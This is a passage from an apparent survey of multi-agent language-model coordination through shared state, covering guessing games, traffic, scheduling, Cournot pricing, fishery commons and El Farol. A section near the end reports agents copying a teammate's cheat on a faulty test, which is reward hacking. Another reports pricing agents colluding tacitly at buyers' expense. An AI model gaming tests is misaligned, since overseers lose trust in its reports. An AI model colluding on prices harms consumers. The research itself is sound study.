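Simple changes to the set-up did not close the gap. In small groups, advice to develop consistent roles and adapt to the group's behaviour made most models slower. Groups that mixed Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek agents did even worse with numerical feedback, averaging 13.82 rounds in small groups and reaching the round limit in every medium and large game.

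The results are limited as a general comparison of people and models because the figures for large groups come from only four groups, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. The experiment is a better guide to what goes wrong in such groups than to how often it would happen with current models.

### Agents that search in the same way

Agents that react less strongly can still miss the target if they all choose the same number. Suppose ten agents are looking for a target sum of 87, and each may choose a whole number from 0 to 50. All of them use binary search, guessing the midpoint of the range that is still open. They start with 25, and the sum of 250 is too high. They then guess 12, 6 and 9, for sums of 120, 60 and 90. Next they try 8, which gives 80 and is too low. As long as all ten choose the same number, the sum is a multiple of ten and can never be 87.

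To reach 87, seven agents must choose 9 and three must choose 8. There are 120 ways to divide the agents like this, and the feedback gives no reason to prefer one over another. The group needs symmetry breaking, which is anything that lets otherwise identical agents choose differently.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) studied this problem with agents that received only directional feedback and were not told the group's size. As a baseline, Riedl simulated agents that follow binary search exactly. Groups of these agents swung between too high and too low, and usually succeeded only when the target was divisible by the number of agents.

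Riedl then ran 7,150 games with groups of 3 to 15 GPT-4.1 agents. Each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%, which compounds to a fall of almost two thirds between 3 agents and 15 (0.92¹² ≈ 0.37). Riedl measured whether each group succeeded, not how far its sum swung, so the results do not show that larger groups oscillate more. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%. Maini and colleagues saw little effect of temperature, but they tested it only in groups of two or three, where chance differences between agents may matter less.

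In the main experiment, Riedl tried to make the agents differ. Groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents played under three conditions, with 200 groups in each. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third, agents also received both a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. Personas led to more lasting differences between agents, for example when some kept guessing higher than others, and the instruction increased these differences further. Yet the success rate did not differ significantly between conditions. One possible reason is that every prompt also recommended binary search, which pushes agents towards the same guesses.

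With four other models, Riedl ran 100 groups per condition. The table shows the percentage of groups that reached the target.

| Model | Rules only | Persona | Persona and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53 | 59 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51 | 71 | 58 |

Personas helped here, by 15 points for Gemini and 20 for Qwen3. Adding the instruction to think about others gave no consistent further gain. In the GPT-4.1 games, it did not matter which personas a group received or how much they differed from one another. Personas may have helped simply by letting the agents tell themselves apart.

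But differences between agents do not solve the problem on their own. Riedl found significant differences in 86% of the Llama-3.1-8B groups given only the rules, yet most of these groups kept overshooting in one direction and then the other. The differences have to offset one another, so that one agent's high guess makes up for another's low one.

Riedl tried to measure this with information theory. Two agents' current guesses carry some information about their next guesses. Riedl calls the information available from either agent's guess alone redundancy, and the information available only from both guesses together synergy. Neither redundancy nor synergy predicted success alone, but groups that had both were more likely to succeed. Riedl takes this to mean that agents need a common aim as well as complementary roles.

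The finding is tentative because the synergy measure depends heavily on how it is calculated. In one check, Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two. After a correction for time trends, the first two conditions showed significant synergy, but the one with the added instruction did not. After a correction for what independent binary searchers would do, the result was the reverse.

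The Qwen3 agents also had trouble interpreting an aggregate outcome. An agent that had guessed 8 and read "too low", then guessed 9 and read "too high", concluded that no whole number was left. It had treated the feedback as being about its own guess alone, although the others had changed theirs too. Some agents noticed that the group was oscillating but kept reconsidering what the others would do and never finished their reasoning. Riedl reduced the problem by adding a line to the prompt telling agents to repeat their last guess if they found themselves reconsidering it more than once.

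### Forty commuters and two unequal roads

A group can also settle without anyone assigning different roles to its members. Liu, Yang and Yin (2025), in *LLM-ABM for Transportation*, simulated 40 agents that chose between two roads on each of 20 days. With f₁ agents on route 1 and f₂ on route 2, the travel times in minutes were:

- t₁ = 20 + 3f₁
- t₂ = 40 + f₂

Setting the two times equal, with f₁ + f₂ = 40, gives 15 agents on route 1, 25 on route 2, and 65 minutes on both. This is a Nash equilibrium because any agent that switched routes would take longer: 68 minutes after moving to route 1, or 66 after moving to route 2.

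On the first day, all 40 agents chose route 1, which is faster when empty, and their trip took 140 minutes. Some then switched to route 2 while others stayed, and after six days of adjustment the group reached the split of 15 and 25 and remained there. If all 40 had switched after the first day, their trip would have taken 80 minutes with route 1 empty, and by the same reasoning they would all have switched back.

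Two features of the set-up kept the reaction weak. The prompt asked agents to behave like people who are reluctant to change their habits, and each agent relied on its own travel history rather than a public report. An agent stuck on route 1 for 140 minutes was not told that the other road had been empty. Once some agents had switched roads, their histories also differed from those of the agents that had stayed, which gave them a reason to choose different routes. The travel times in this simulation were therefore not a fully shared environment state, and the result is weak evidence of what would happen if all 40 agents read the times for both roads every morning.

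Liu and colleagues tested the effect of habit in a different problem, in which 40 agents chose when to leave for work on a shared road with a bottleneck. With the full prompt, the agents gradually concentrated their departures between 8:00 and 8:15, and the share that arrived late fell from over 40% in the first ten days to 16% in the last ten. Without the instruction about habits, agents made large changes after every delay, and the group settled more slowly or not at all. The prompt also reminded agents that others were adjusting their departure times. Without this reminder, agents kept meeting congestion and leaving even earlier. Liu and colleagues give no figures for the tests that removed parts of the prompt, and they did not repeat those tests for the choice of route.

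By contrast, the agents that Goodyear and colleagues gave a full transcript kept crowding onto one of two identical roads. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, Sun and Li (2025) also found persistent instability when they left route choice entirely to a language model. They tested three road networks, including Sioux Falls, a common test case in traffic research. In their own method, the model only judges which routes went well, and ordinary code makes gradually smaller adjustments. This method settled close to equilibrium on all three networks.

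The single 20-day run by Liu and colleagues therefore shows that a group of language-model agents can find a balance from experience, but not that groups usually will. The prompt about habits may also explain much of the result.

### Can a shared state replace messages?

The agents in the guessing game might have solved it easily if one of them could have told the others which numbers to choose. In other tasks, the shared state may contain enough information to make such messages unnecessary. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* tests this on a scheduling problem where agents must assign meetings to rooms over five days without double-booking anyone.

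The schedule has 20 two-hour blocks. Ordinary code gives each block a "pressure" score that rises with empty slots, double bookings and uneven room use. Agents propose changes to blocks with high pressure. The code tests each proposal on a copy of the schedule and applies it only if it lowers the pressure. The agents do not talk to one another. A trial counts as solved if they place every meeting within 50 steps without a double booking.

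The study compares this method with four others, running 270 trials of each. All five methods used the same small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of trials each method solved.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure field | 86.7 | 43.3 | 15.6 | 48.5 |
| Conversation between three roles | 33.3 | 0 | 0 | 11.1 |
| Hierarchy | 4.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
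| Blocks in fixed order | – | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Blocks at random | – | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Scheduling suits this approach because improving one block does not make the others worse. The paper considers a change that lowers one block's pressure by at least δ and raises any other block's by at most ε. With n blocks, the total pressure is guaranteed to fall if δ is greater than (n − 1)ε. If the total starts at P₀, the group reaches a stable schedule in at most P₀ / (δ − (n − 1)ε) steps. With 20 blocks, lowering one block's pressure by 1 is guaranteed to reduce the total only if the pressure of each of the other 19 rises by less than about 0.05. In the scheduling task, ε is zero because each block's pressure depends only on its own contents.

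Congested roads do not meet this condition, since every agent that joins a road slows down the others. Commuters also cannot test a journey on a copy of the road network before they leave. The scheduling agents check proposals on a copy, which stops a bad proposal before it does any harm, so they cannot overshoot as the guessing groups did.

The comparison with messages is much less fair than it looks from the solve rates alone. In the conversation method, a coordinator picked a block, a proposer suggested a change, and a validator approved or rejected it. All three were small language models, and the group applied whatever the validator approved. The pressure-field agents had exact code to catch their mistakes. They also worked on several blocks at a time, while the conversation dealt with one. Each pressure-field trial used about 617,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes,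 compared with 161,000 for conversation. But the pressure field used slightly fewer tokens per solved problem, 1.27 million against 1.45 million.

The hierarchy had the same exact check but failed for a different reason. A single agent always worked on the block with the highest pressure, so if the check rejected its proposal, the agent chose the same block again. In 180 of the 270 trials, none of its proposals were accepted. The paper attributes part of this failure to coordination overhead, but the hierarchy used only about 38,000 tokens per trial, the fewest of all five methods. A rule to skip a block after several failed attempts might have removed much of the problem, so the 1.5% result is weak evidence about hierarchies in general.

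A further test suggests that coordination between agents contributes little to the pressure field's success. One agent solved 25 of 30 easy schedules, two agents solved 28, and four solved 25. The benefit seems to come mainly from a state that shows where the problems are, an exact check, and work on many blocks at once. Testing whether the state can replace messages would require giving the conversing agents the same check and the same number of attempts.

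The decay in the pressure field makes agents return to parts of the schedule that once seemed finished. Agents solved 29 of 30 easy problems with decay and 26 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A short pause before any agent could change the same block again made no difference.

The notebook experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues offers a cleaner comparison, because its shared and private stores differed only in who could see the entries. During that comparison, a scheduler had every agent take one step before any took the next. In earlier runs, the agents worked at their own pace and read one another's entries just as often.

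Most of the nine models in the study did worse. In the original set-up, both agents submitted the correct answer in 48 of 50 runs with GPT-6 Astra, 34 of 50 with GPT-5.4 and none of 50 with Claude Sonnet 5. Agents using Gemini 3.7 Flash failed in all 100 runs. The models differed mainly in whether their agents wrote down an intermediate result. The agents that needed each other's numbers wrote something in only 9 of the 50 runs with Claude Sonnet 5 and in none of the 100 with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

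These models could use the information when the store contained it. When the researchers placed both halves there beforehand, Gemini 3.7 Flash agents succeeded in all 50 runs in each of the two implementations, and Claude Sonnet 5 agents succeeded in 48 and 50. Across all models, a listing showed an agent another agent's entry in 501 runs, and in 493 of those, some agent went on to read another's entry. A price or a travel time does not depend on this kind of habit, because the environment records every agent's action whether or not the agent intends to leave a trace.

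The success rates also depended on the set-up. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol without seeing the original code or results. With the original prompts, the pattern was broadly the same, although GPT-5.4-mini agents read each other's entries in 25% of usable runs instead of 53%. With newly written prompts, GPT-6 Astra's success fell to 13 of 50 runs. The drop may be due to the new prompts, to the lower reasoning-effort setting used in those runs, or to both.

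The agents appear to have been keeping notes for themselves, and were probably not trying to communicate. With GPT-6 Astra, agents that needed each other's numbers wrote to the store in all 50 runs, whether it was shared or private, and their prompts gave them no way to tell the difference. They stored their notes under names from the task, such as "C_A", and their partners knew what to look for because the partners' tasks used the same names.

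## How a public result sustains cooperation or collusion

The shared notebook and the meeting schedule helped agents whose goals did not conflict. A firm that limits its output to keep prices high, or a fisher who leaves fish in the lake, faces a harder problem because others can profit from that restraint. Each firm or fisher can use a public result, such as the last price or the remaining stock, to judge whether the others held back last round, and hold back this round only if they did, without exchanging messages.

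### Two firms and the weight of the future

Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs. In each round they choose their quantities at the same time, and the price is 100 − Q, where Q is the total quantity. This is a Cournot game. Firm 1 earns q₁(100 − q₁ − q₂), so its best response to q₂ is q₁ = (100 − q₂)/2. Both firms are best responding to each other only when each produces 33.3 units. Their combined profit is highest when they produce 50 units in total.

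| | Firm 1's quantity | Firm 2's quantity | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| Collusion | 25 | 25 | 50 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Firm 1 deviates for one round | 37.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 1,406 | 938 |

If the firms met only once, each would produce more than 25 units. When they meet repeatedly, each can base its output on the price, producing 25 units as long as the price has always been 50, and 33.3 units in every round after the price first falls below 50. Let δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a firm puts on profit one round later. This weight can also stand for the probability that another round follows.

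- Colluding in every round is worth 1,250 + 1,250δ + 1,250δ² + … = 1,250/(1 − δ).
- Deviating now is worth 1,406.25 + 1,111.1δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging shows that colluding pays at least as well if

δ ≥ (1,406.25 − 1,250) / (1,406.25 − 1,111.1) = 9/17 ≈ 0.53

A problem set from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the same threshold for an equivalent game. If δ is the chance of another round, the threat can sustain collusion in a game that lasts a little over two rounds on average. The threat is believable because producing 33.3 units each is a Nash equilibrium, so if one firm expects the other to carry out the threat, it can do no better than to do the same. The threat cannot sustain collusion if both firms know which round is the last. Both will deviate in that round because no later round remains in which to punish them. That removes the reason to hold back in the round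 before, and so on back to the first round.

A temporary punishment can sustain collusion. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a course chapter on implicit cartels, describes "carrot and stick" strategies, in which firms return to cooperation after a harsh punishment. In this game, one round at 41.7 units each is enough if δ is at least 9/32 (about 0.28), provided that another round of punishment follows whenever a firm skips its part.

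### What a total hides

With two firms, each can tell from the price whether the other deviated. A firm that produced 25 units and sees a price of 37.5 knows that the other produced 37.5 units. With three firms, an honest firm that sees a low price knows that at least one of the other two produced too much, but not which one. Because all three sell at the same price, it can punish the offender only by lowering the price for everyone, including any other honest firm.

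Firms in larger groups are also more tempted to deviate. With n firms, the threshold for δ is (n + 1)² / ((n + 1)² + 4n), which is 0.53 for two firms, 0.64 for five and 0.75 for ten.

In a real market, factors other than the firms' output also move the price. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed a cartel whose members can see the price but not one another's output or the state of demand. The members agree on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they all produce the Cournot quantity for a fixed number of rounds and then go back to colluding.

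The two-firm game shows the difficulty if the price is multiplied by a random factor equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.7 and 1.3. With a trigger price of 40, two firms that both keep to 25 units accidentally start a price war in one round out of six. If one of them produces 37.5 units, the chance of a price war rises to 61%. Lowering the trigger to 36 cuts false alarms to about 3%, but it also cuts the chance of catching the deviator to 43%.

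In Green and Porter's equilibrium, no firm ever deviates, and weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this but still raise output when the price falls, because if they ignored low prices, each would have a reason to overproduce. Once a firm expects the others to produce the Cournot quantity, its best response is to do the same. An outside observer who sees prices collapse from time to time could therefore mistake a working cartel for a series of failed ones. A false report of a low price would set off the same punishment as a real drop in demand.

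Green and Porter thought that such an elaborate scheme would probably need an explicit agreement, although firms could in principle arrive at it without one. That possibility is easier to test with language-model agents, because a researcher can remove every channel of communication between them except the public result.

### Agents that set quantities and bids

Yao and colleagues gave agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro the two-firm Cournot game above, with 15 in place of 100. In equilibrium each agent produces 5 units, but their joint profit is highest when each produces 3.75. After every round, each agent learned the resulting price or allocation, and in two-agent games it could also tell what the other had done.

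How the agents used this feedback depended on the time horizon in the prompt. Agents told to consider only the current round settled at the Nash equilibrium. Those told to maximise their total profit over all rounds changed their actions very slowly, so the outcome depended on where they started. Agents given no horizon wavered between the two styles, and play became unstable.

Agents cooperated when given a third prompt, written for the bidding game. They were told that if all bidders lowered their bids by the same factor, each would keep its share and pay less. They were also advised to signal with a low bid, match others who did the same and punish those who exploited them. In three trials of ten rounds, two agents moved from the equilibrium to the outcome with the highest joint payoff. This shows that agents can carry out such a strategy by reading past results, but the prompt had already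 given them the strategy.

In one Cournot run, both agents started at 5 units and built up cooperation by cutting output. In round 2, Agent 1 cut its output to 4 and earned 24 while its partner earned 30. Agent 1 then cut to 3.75, the partner followed to 4, and by round 5 both produced 3.75 and earned about 28 each. To test how stable this was, the researchers made the partner produce 5.625 in round 6, the most profitable one-round deviation. Agent 1 responded by raising its output to 5. When the partner's output dropped to 2.5 in the next round, Agent 1 returned to 3.75.

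This is more forgiving than the threat to revert forever. Cooperation suffered more lasting damage as the last round approached. In a separate ten-round run, an agent raised its output to 4.5 in round 9, and play ended with an output of 5.25, which is the best response to 4.5. The theory predicts deviation in the last round, but it also predicts that fully rational players would never have started cooperating.

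In groups of more than two, agents cooperated when they could see each individual action but behaved erratically when they saw only the sum, even though the sum is all an agent needs to calculate its own payoff. Yao and colleagues conclude that the agents care about fairness, which they cannot judge from a sum. The monitoring problem is another possible explanation, since an agent cannot match cooperators and punish exploiters if it does not know which are which. The two conditions also differed in whether agents knew how many others were playing. Those that saw only the sum did not know, and they wrote in their reasoning that this stopped them from estimating the joint payoff.

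### Agents that set prices

Pricing experiments usually give agents more than a total. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), each of four competing agents receives a table showing all four prices and its own sales and profit for the last 20 periods. If one agent cuts its price, the other three see the cut one period later. The agents cannot communicate, and the prompt mentions neither coordination nor undercutting.

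Under these conditions, the outcome depends on the agents' patience and how many there are, as the theory suggests. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that agents told to care about future profit raised prices above the competitive level, while agents told to care only about the present did not. The increase was 22% with two patient agents, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. The decline after three agents fits the theory, but the rise from two to three does not. Pairing a language model with a simpler learning algorithm also broke the collusion, because the algorithm could not interpret the language model's cooperative prices.

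There is some evidence that fear of punishment helps sustain collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers searched the agents' written plans for concern about price wars. Agents expressed this concern more often when their prompt led them to focus on sustaining prices than when it led them to focus on undercutting and exploration. Nobody had told either group to collude, so a developer could unknowingly produce a cartel through a small difference in wording.

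When agents observe mainly the effect of total output, a small firm has less reason to fear retaliation for overproducing. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) ran markets of five unequal firms, all managed by GPT-4. The larger firms produced less than their Nash quantities, which raised the price. The smallest produced more than its Nash quantity, but this barely moved the price and did not seriously threaten the others. All five earned at least as much as they would have at the Nash equilibrium. Firms can also make defection easier to detect by dividing up the market, because a firm that enters another's territory is easy to identify. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which firms run by language models specialised in different products without communicating.

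Theoretical and experimental results differ on how longer memory affects cooperation and collusion. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) proves, for one model of learning in repeated Cournot games, that longer recall never lowers the degree of collusion that agents expect and can raise it. The agents in *The Memory Curse* often cooperated less with a longer record, because old defections stayed in the prompt. A regulator therefore could not rely on either a longer or a shorter history to keep prices competitive.

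### A lake with a hundred tons of fish

In the Governance of the Commons Simulation, or GovSim, restraint protects a shared resource. In the main scenario of *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the 100-ton limit, but if it falls below 5 tons it collapses permanently. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics.

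The shared state here is the stock, which, unlike a price, carries the effects of earlier rounds forward. From a full lake, the five agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 each. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 40 and recovers to 80, then falls to 20 and recovers to 40, and in the third month there is not enough left for everyone's catch. Agents can tell from the stock how much is safe to take, because half of it will always grow back. They are still tempted to take more because, although a ton left in the water becomes two tons next month when the stock is below the limit, an agent that expects an equal split will get only 0.4 tons of that.

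The threat of a price war, which supports collusion between firms, also works badly here. Firms can raise prices again after a price war, but fishers who punish a greedy neighbour by overfishing may destroy the lake's fish stock.

In GovSim, agents see the stock and, after each harvest, every agent's catch, which they discuss freely. Most models available in 2024 still failed to sustain the resource. GPT-4o kept it alive for all 12 months in 53% of its runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%, while eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never did so. Adding a one-sentence warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount extended survival by four months on average. Piatti and colleagues present the warning as a form of moral reasoning, asking what would happen if everybody did the same, but it also gave the agents a limit they would otherwise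 have had to calculate.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery scenario with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and the newly added DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months in every run, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and the Llama, Mistral and small Qwen models collapsed within two months. GPT-4o lasted the full year but caught only 59% of what it could have taken safely. The study also tested an equivalent problem in which rubbish piles up in a shared house and residents must remove it. Most of the models that had emptied the lake succeeded in this version.

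### What the stock achieves and what discussion achieves

In the first month of GovSim, the agents harvest before they have talked. Curvo and colleagues attribute the early collapses largely to this lack of discussion. But GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 limited their harvests that month knowing only the rules and the size of the stock, so a capable model does not need discussion to find the safe amount.

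Discussion did help after that. When Piatti and colleagues removed it for the four best models, the agents overused the resource by 22%. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on a limit at or below the safe amount. Curvo and colleagues also saw discussion help in mixed groups. A single GPT-4o-mini agent in a group with four DeepSeek-V3 agents took too much at first, but cut its catch after the others proposed a limit, and the fish stock survived in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, the stock survived in one run out of three. With three GPT-4o-mini agents and two DeepSeek-V3 agents, it collapsed in the first month, before any conversation could help.

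In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed discussion and changed how the agents reasoned. All five agents ran the same Qwen3.5 model and differed only in a public label, from A0 to A4. The table gives the average number of rounds, out of 12, that the resource survived across the three scenarios.

| Instructions for reasoning | Rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Choose the single most useful action | 3.2 |
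| Predict the others and give a best response | 3.9 |
| Work out how the task should be divided, then take your part | 10.2 |
| The same, without seeing the others' past actions | 9.8 |

The last row is the clearest evidence that a stock level can take the place of messages. These agents could not see who had taken what, so they could not punish anyone, yet they did almost as well as agents with the full record. Predicting the others helped little because an agent that expects its neighbours to harvest has a reason to harvest first. However, the successful agents were instructed to check whether one agent's use of a resource leaves less for the others, and if so to divide it. This gave them a convention that agents in the original GovSim had to negotiate. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that every agent in GovSim has the same right to the resource. This also makes an equal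 split easy to find.

Talking can also let agents agree on rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a lake write harvest rules as short programs and vote on them. The rules can fine an agent that takes too much, which punishes the offender without harming the lake. The method reached its limits when the lake could no longer feed all five. Agents drafted laws that would remove some members to save the rest, but almost always voted them down.

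In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) kept GovSim's discussions and added statements about how the agents regarded each other. Groups with friendly relations generally managed the resource better than groups with hostile ones, but whether friendly groups also did better than groups without any such statement depended on the model.

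Newer models still fail when the state is harder to read. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) placed teams of five agents in an orchard where apples grow back faster when more remain nearby. The agents could not communicate, had to discover some of the rules, and saw only the area around them, not a figure for the whole orchard. Every team stripped the orchard bare, including those running GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, although the Claude team made it last much longer. In later trials the Claude agents stopped waiting for regrowth, writing in their notes that the others took whatever they left. A Claude agent in a team with four other models likewise concluded that "apples held back mostly go to others."

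### Who pays for the restraint

GovSim counts restraint as success because everyone affected by it takes part in the game. In the two-firm game, restraint also affects the buyers, who are not players. Collusion cuts the quantity sold from 66.7 to 50 units and raises the price from 33.3 to 50. The firms' combined profit rises by 278. The buyers' gain from trade, which is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they did pay, falls from 2,222 to 1,250. This loss of 972 is more than three times the firms' gain.

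The bidding game has the same feature. In Yao and colleagues' example, two agents at equilibrium each bid 0.5, get half the capacity and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they still split the capacity equally, but each earns 0.9. The capacity is fully used either way, so the extra profit comes entirely from the network operator, whose income falls from 1 to 0.2. Yao and colleagues call this the social optimum, which is correct only if the operator's income is excluded.

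Whether it is safe for agents to hold back as long as others do therefore depends on the setting. A developer who trains agents to be patient and forgiving so that they preserve shared resources may also be training them to keep prices high. If the public record shows every agent's action, an agent that overfishes can be fined, but an agent that cuts its price can also be easily punished.

### When the record shows a teammate's cheat

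Agents can also learn how to break a rule from a record of individual actions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer. The instructions forbade code written to fit particular tests, and an honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. In team conditions, each agent could open a file with the code its teammates had submitted, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not.

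Among agents using GPT-5.6-luna, 7% of those working alone cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work and 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Other OpenAI models reacted the same way, though some less strongly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

This file showed a peer's working code and the reward it had earned, whereas an aggregate signal such as a price shows only that somebody overproduced. Both the code and the reward seem to matter. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent reduced copying from 96% to 68%, which suggests that agents took the acceptance as permission. But 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw, perhaps because the code showed them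 a way to pass. Vaid did not test whether an aggregate, such as the number of teammates that had passed, would have the same effect.

The incentives also differ from those in the pricing and fishing games. A cheating agent took nothing from its teammates, so they had no reason to punish it. They could warn one another, and the timing of a warning made a large difference. After an honest teammate had named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record was unlabelled, and 82% cheated if the record already marked it as accepted.

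## Why a shared forecast fails when capacity is limited

Ten commuters all switched to the road that had been faster the day before, each forecasting that it would be fast again. The forecast failed because all ten acted on it. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) turned this kind of failure into a problem about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe with live music on Thursdays.

Each week, 100 people decide whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 of them come. They cannot consult one another, and they know only the attendance in past weeks. Each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 people to come, and otherwise stays at home. The attendance record is a shared environment state, and the problem is an anti-coordination game.

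If everyone forecasts in the same way, the forecast makes itself false:

1. All 100 people read the same attendance record.
2. They apply the same rule to it, so they arrive at the same forecast.
3. If the forecast is below 60, all of them go. If it is above 60, all of them stay at home.
4. Attendance is therefore 100 after a low forecast and 0 after a high one.

The Santa Fe Institute's *The El Farol Bar Problem* compares this failure to the Liar's Paradox, in which the sentence "This sentence is false" can be neither true nor false.

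A cleverer rule does not help if everyone adopts it. Suppose the last two attendance figures were 22 and 35. If everyone expects the same attendance as last week, the next four figures are 100, 0, 100 and 0. If everyone expects the same attendance as two weeks ago, the figures are 100, 100, 0 and 0. One person who noticed either pattern could use it to choose uncrowded weeks. But if all 100 people predict a full bar next week, they all stay at home and the bar is empty.

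### What the argument depends on

The conclusion assumes that people use the same rule and the same data, choose at the same time, and compete for limited room. It may not hold if any one of these assumptions is false.

People with different rules can reach different forecasts from the same record. In Arthur's example, the latest weekly attendance figures are 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. A person who expects the same attendance as last week forecasts 35 and goes. Another reflects last week's figure around 50, forecasts 65 and stays at home. Different forecasts split the group only if they fall on both sides of 60. If every rule predicted fewer than 60 people, all 100 would still go.

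The shared rule must also give a definite answer. If all 100 people followed the rule "go with probability 0.6", each using a private random number, attendance would vary around 60 even though they had the same rule and information.

Different data can have the same effect as different rules. If people knew only how crowded the bar had been on their own visits, some could go and others stay home even if they all followed the same rule. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, 40 commuters each relied on data from their own journeys and settled into a stable split. Small differences in data may not be enough, since a person who sees a figure of 30 and another who sees 35 would both go.

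Simultaneous choice matters for the same reason as on the congested roads. If people arrived one at a time and could count those inside, the first 59 would enter and the rest would turn back. Even having people learn at different times can help. Sherrington and Galla, in *The minority game*, simulated agents that made a choice in every round but reconsidered their strategies only at intervals. The group oscillated when all the agents reconsidered at the same moments. Giving each agent its own random timing reduced the oscillations, and enough spread in the timing eliminated them.

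If the bar had comfortable room for all 100 people, everyone could go every week and correctly expect everyone else to be there. If people preferred a full bar, a forecast of high attendance would come true because people acted on it, as the report of a fast road did for the drivers clearing snow.

### Why average attendance is a poor test

Arthur dropped the first condition in a computer experiment. He wrote several dozen forecasting rules and gave each of 100 simulated people a random set of them, for example 6, 12 or 23. Each person tracked the accuracy of their rules and acted on the most accurate one so far. Attendance kept fluctuating, but its average always converged to 60.

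The mix of forecasts in use also settled, with about 60% of them below 60 people and 40% above. If 70% had been above 60 for some time, only about 30 people would have come. Rules that forecast about 30 would then have proved accurate, and more people would have used them. Regular cycles in attendance disappeared as well, because people who detected a cycle acted on it and so broke it.

Arthur left the reader to consider the case where everyone holds the same set of rules. If they also scored the rules in the same way, they would all pick the same one each week, barring ties, and the original argument would apply again. This case is closer to a group of identical language-model agents. Each agent may be able to think of many forecasting rules, but that does not help if they all choose the same one.

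In *Shedding light on El Farol*, Challet, Marsili and Ottino argue that reaching an average attendance of 60 is trivial. A person who picks a forecast at random between 0 and 100 gets a number below 60, and so goes, about 60% of the time, so a hundred people doing this produce the right average without learning anything. An average can also hide extreme swings, as it did in the experiment with two routes.

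Challet and colleagues therefore measure waste as the average of (A − L)² over rounds, where A is attendance and L is capacity, so both empty seats and excess visitors count. Learning can make a group do worse by this measure. In their simulations with only two rounds of memory, agents that adapted to past results did worse than agents that attended at random with the right probability.

### The Minority Game

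In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, Challet and Zhang simplified the bar problem to study these fluctuations. In their Minority Game, an odd number N of agents each choose one of two sides in every round, and those on the less crowded side win. The public record shows only which side won in each of the last M rounds.

A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible record. With M = 3 there are 2³ = 8 possible records, such as "0, 1, 1", and therefore 2⁸ = 256 possible strategies. Each agent receives a few strategies at random and keeps them for the whole game. After every round, it gives a point to each of its strategies that would have won, including those it didn't use. It then plays the strategy with the most points in the next round.

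If 101 agents each chose a side by tossing a fair coin, the number on one side would have a standard deviation of about 5. In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo ran the game with 101 agents that held two strategies each, and varied the memory length M. With a short memory, the number on one side varied much more than with coin tosses. The variation was smallest at M = 6, where the agents did better than coin tossers, and slowly rose back to the coin-toss level with longer memories.

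Savit and colleagues explain the wide swings as follows. Suppose the record "0, 1, 1" appears for the first time and side 1 happens to win. Every strategy that recommends side 1 after this record gains a point. When the record next appears, an agent tends to choose side 1 if at least one of its two strategies recommends it, which has a probability of 1 − ½ × ½ = 75%. About 76 of the 101 agents therefore choose side 1 and lose. The strategies that recommended side 0 now gain a point, which evens the scores, so the agents split roughly at random again when the record appears a third time.

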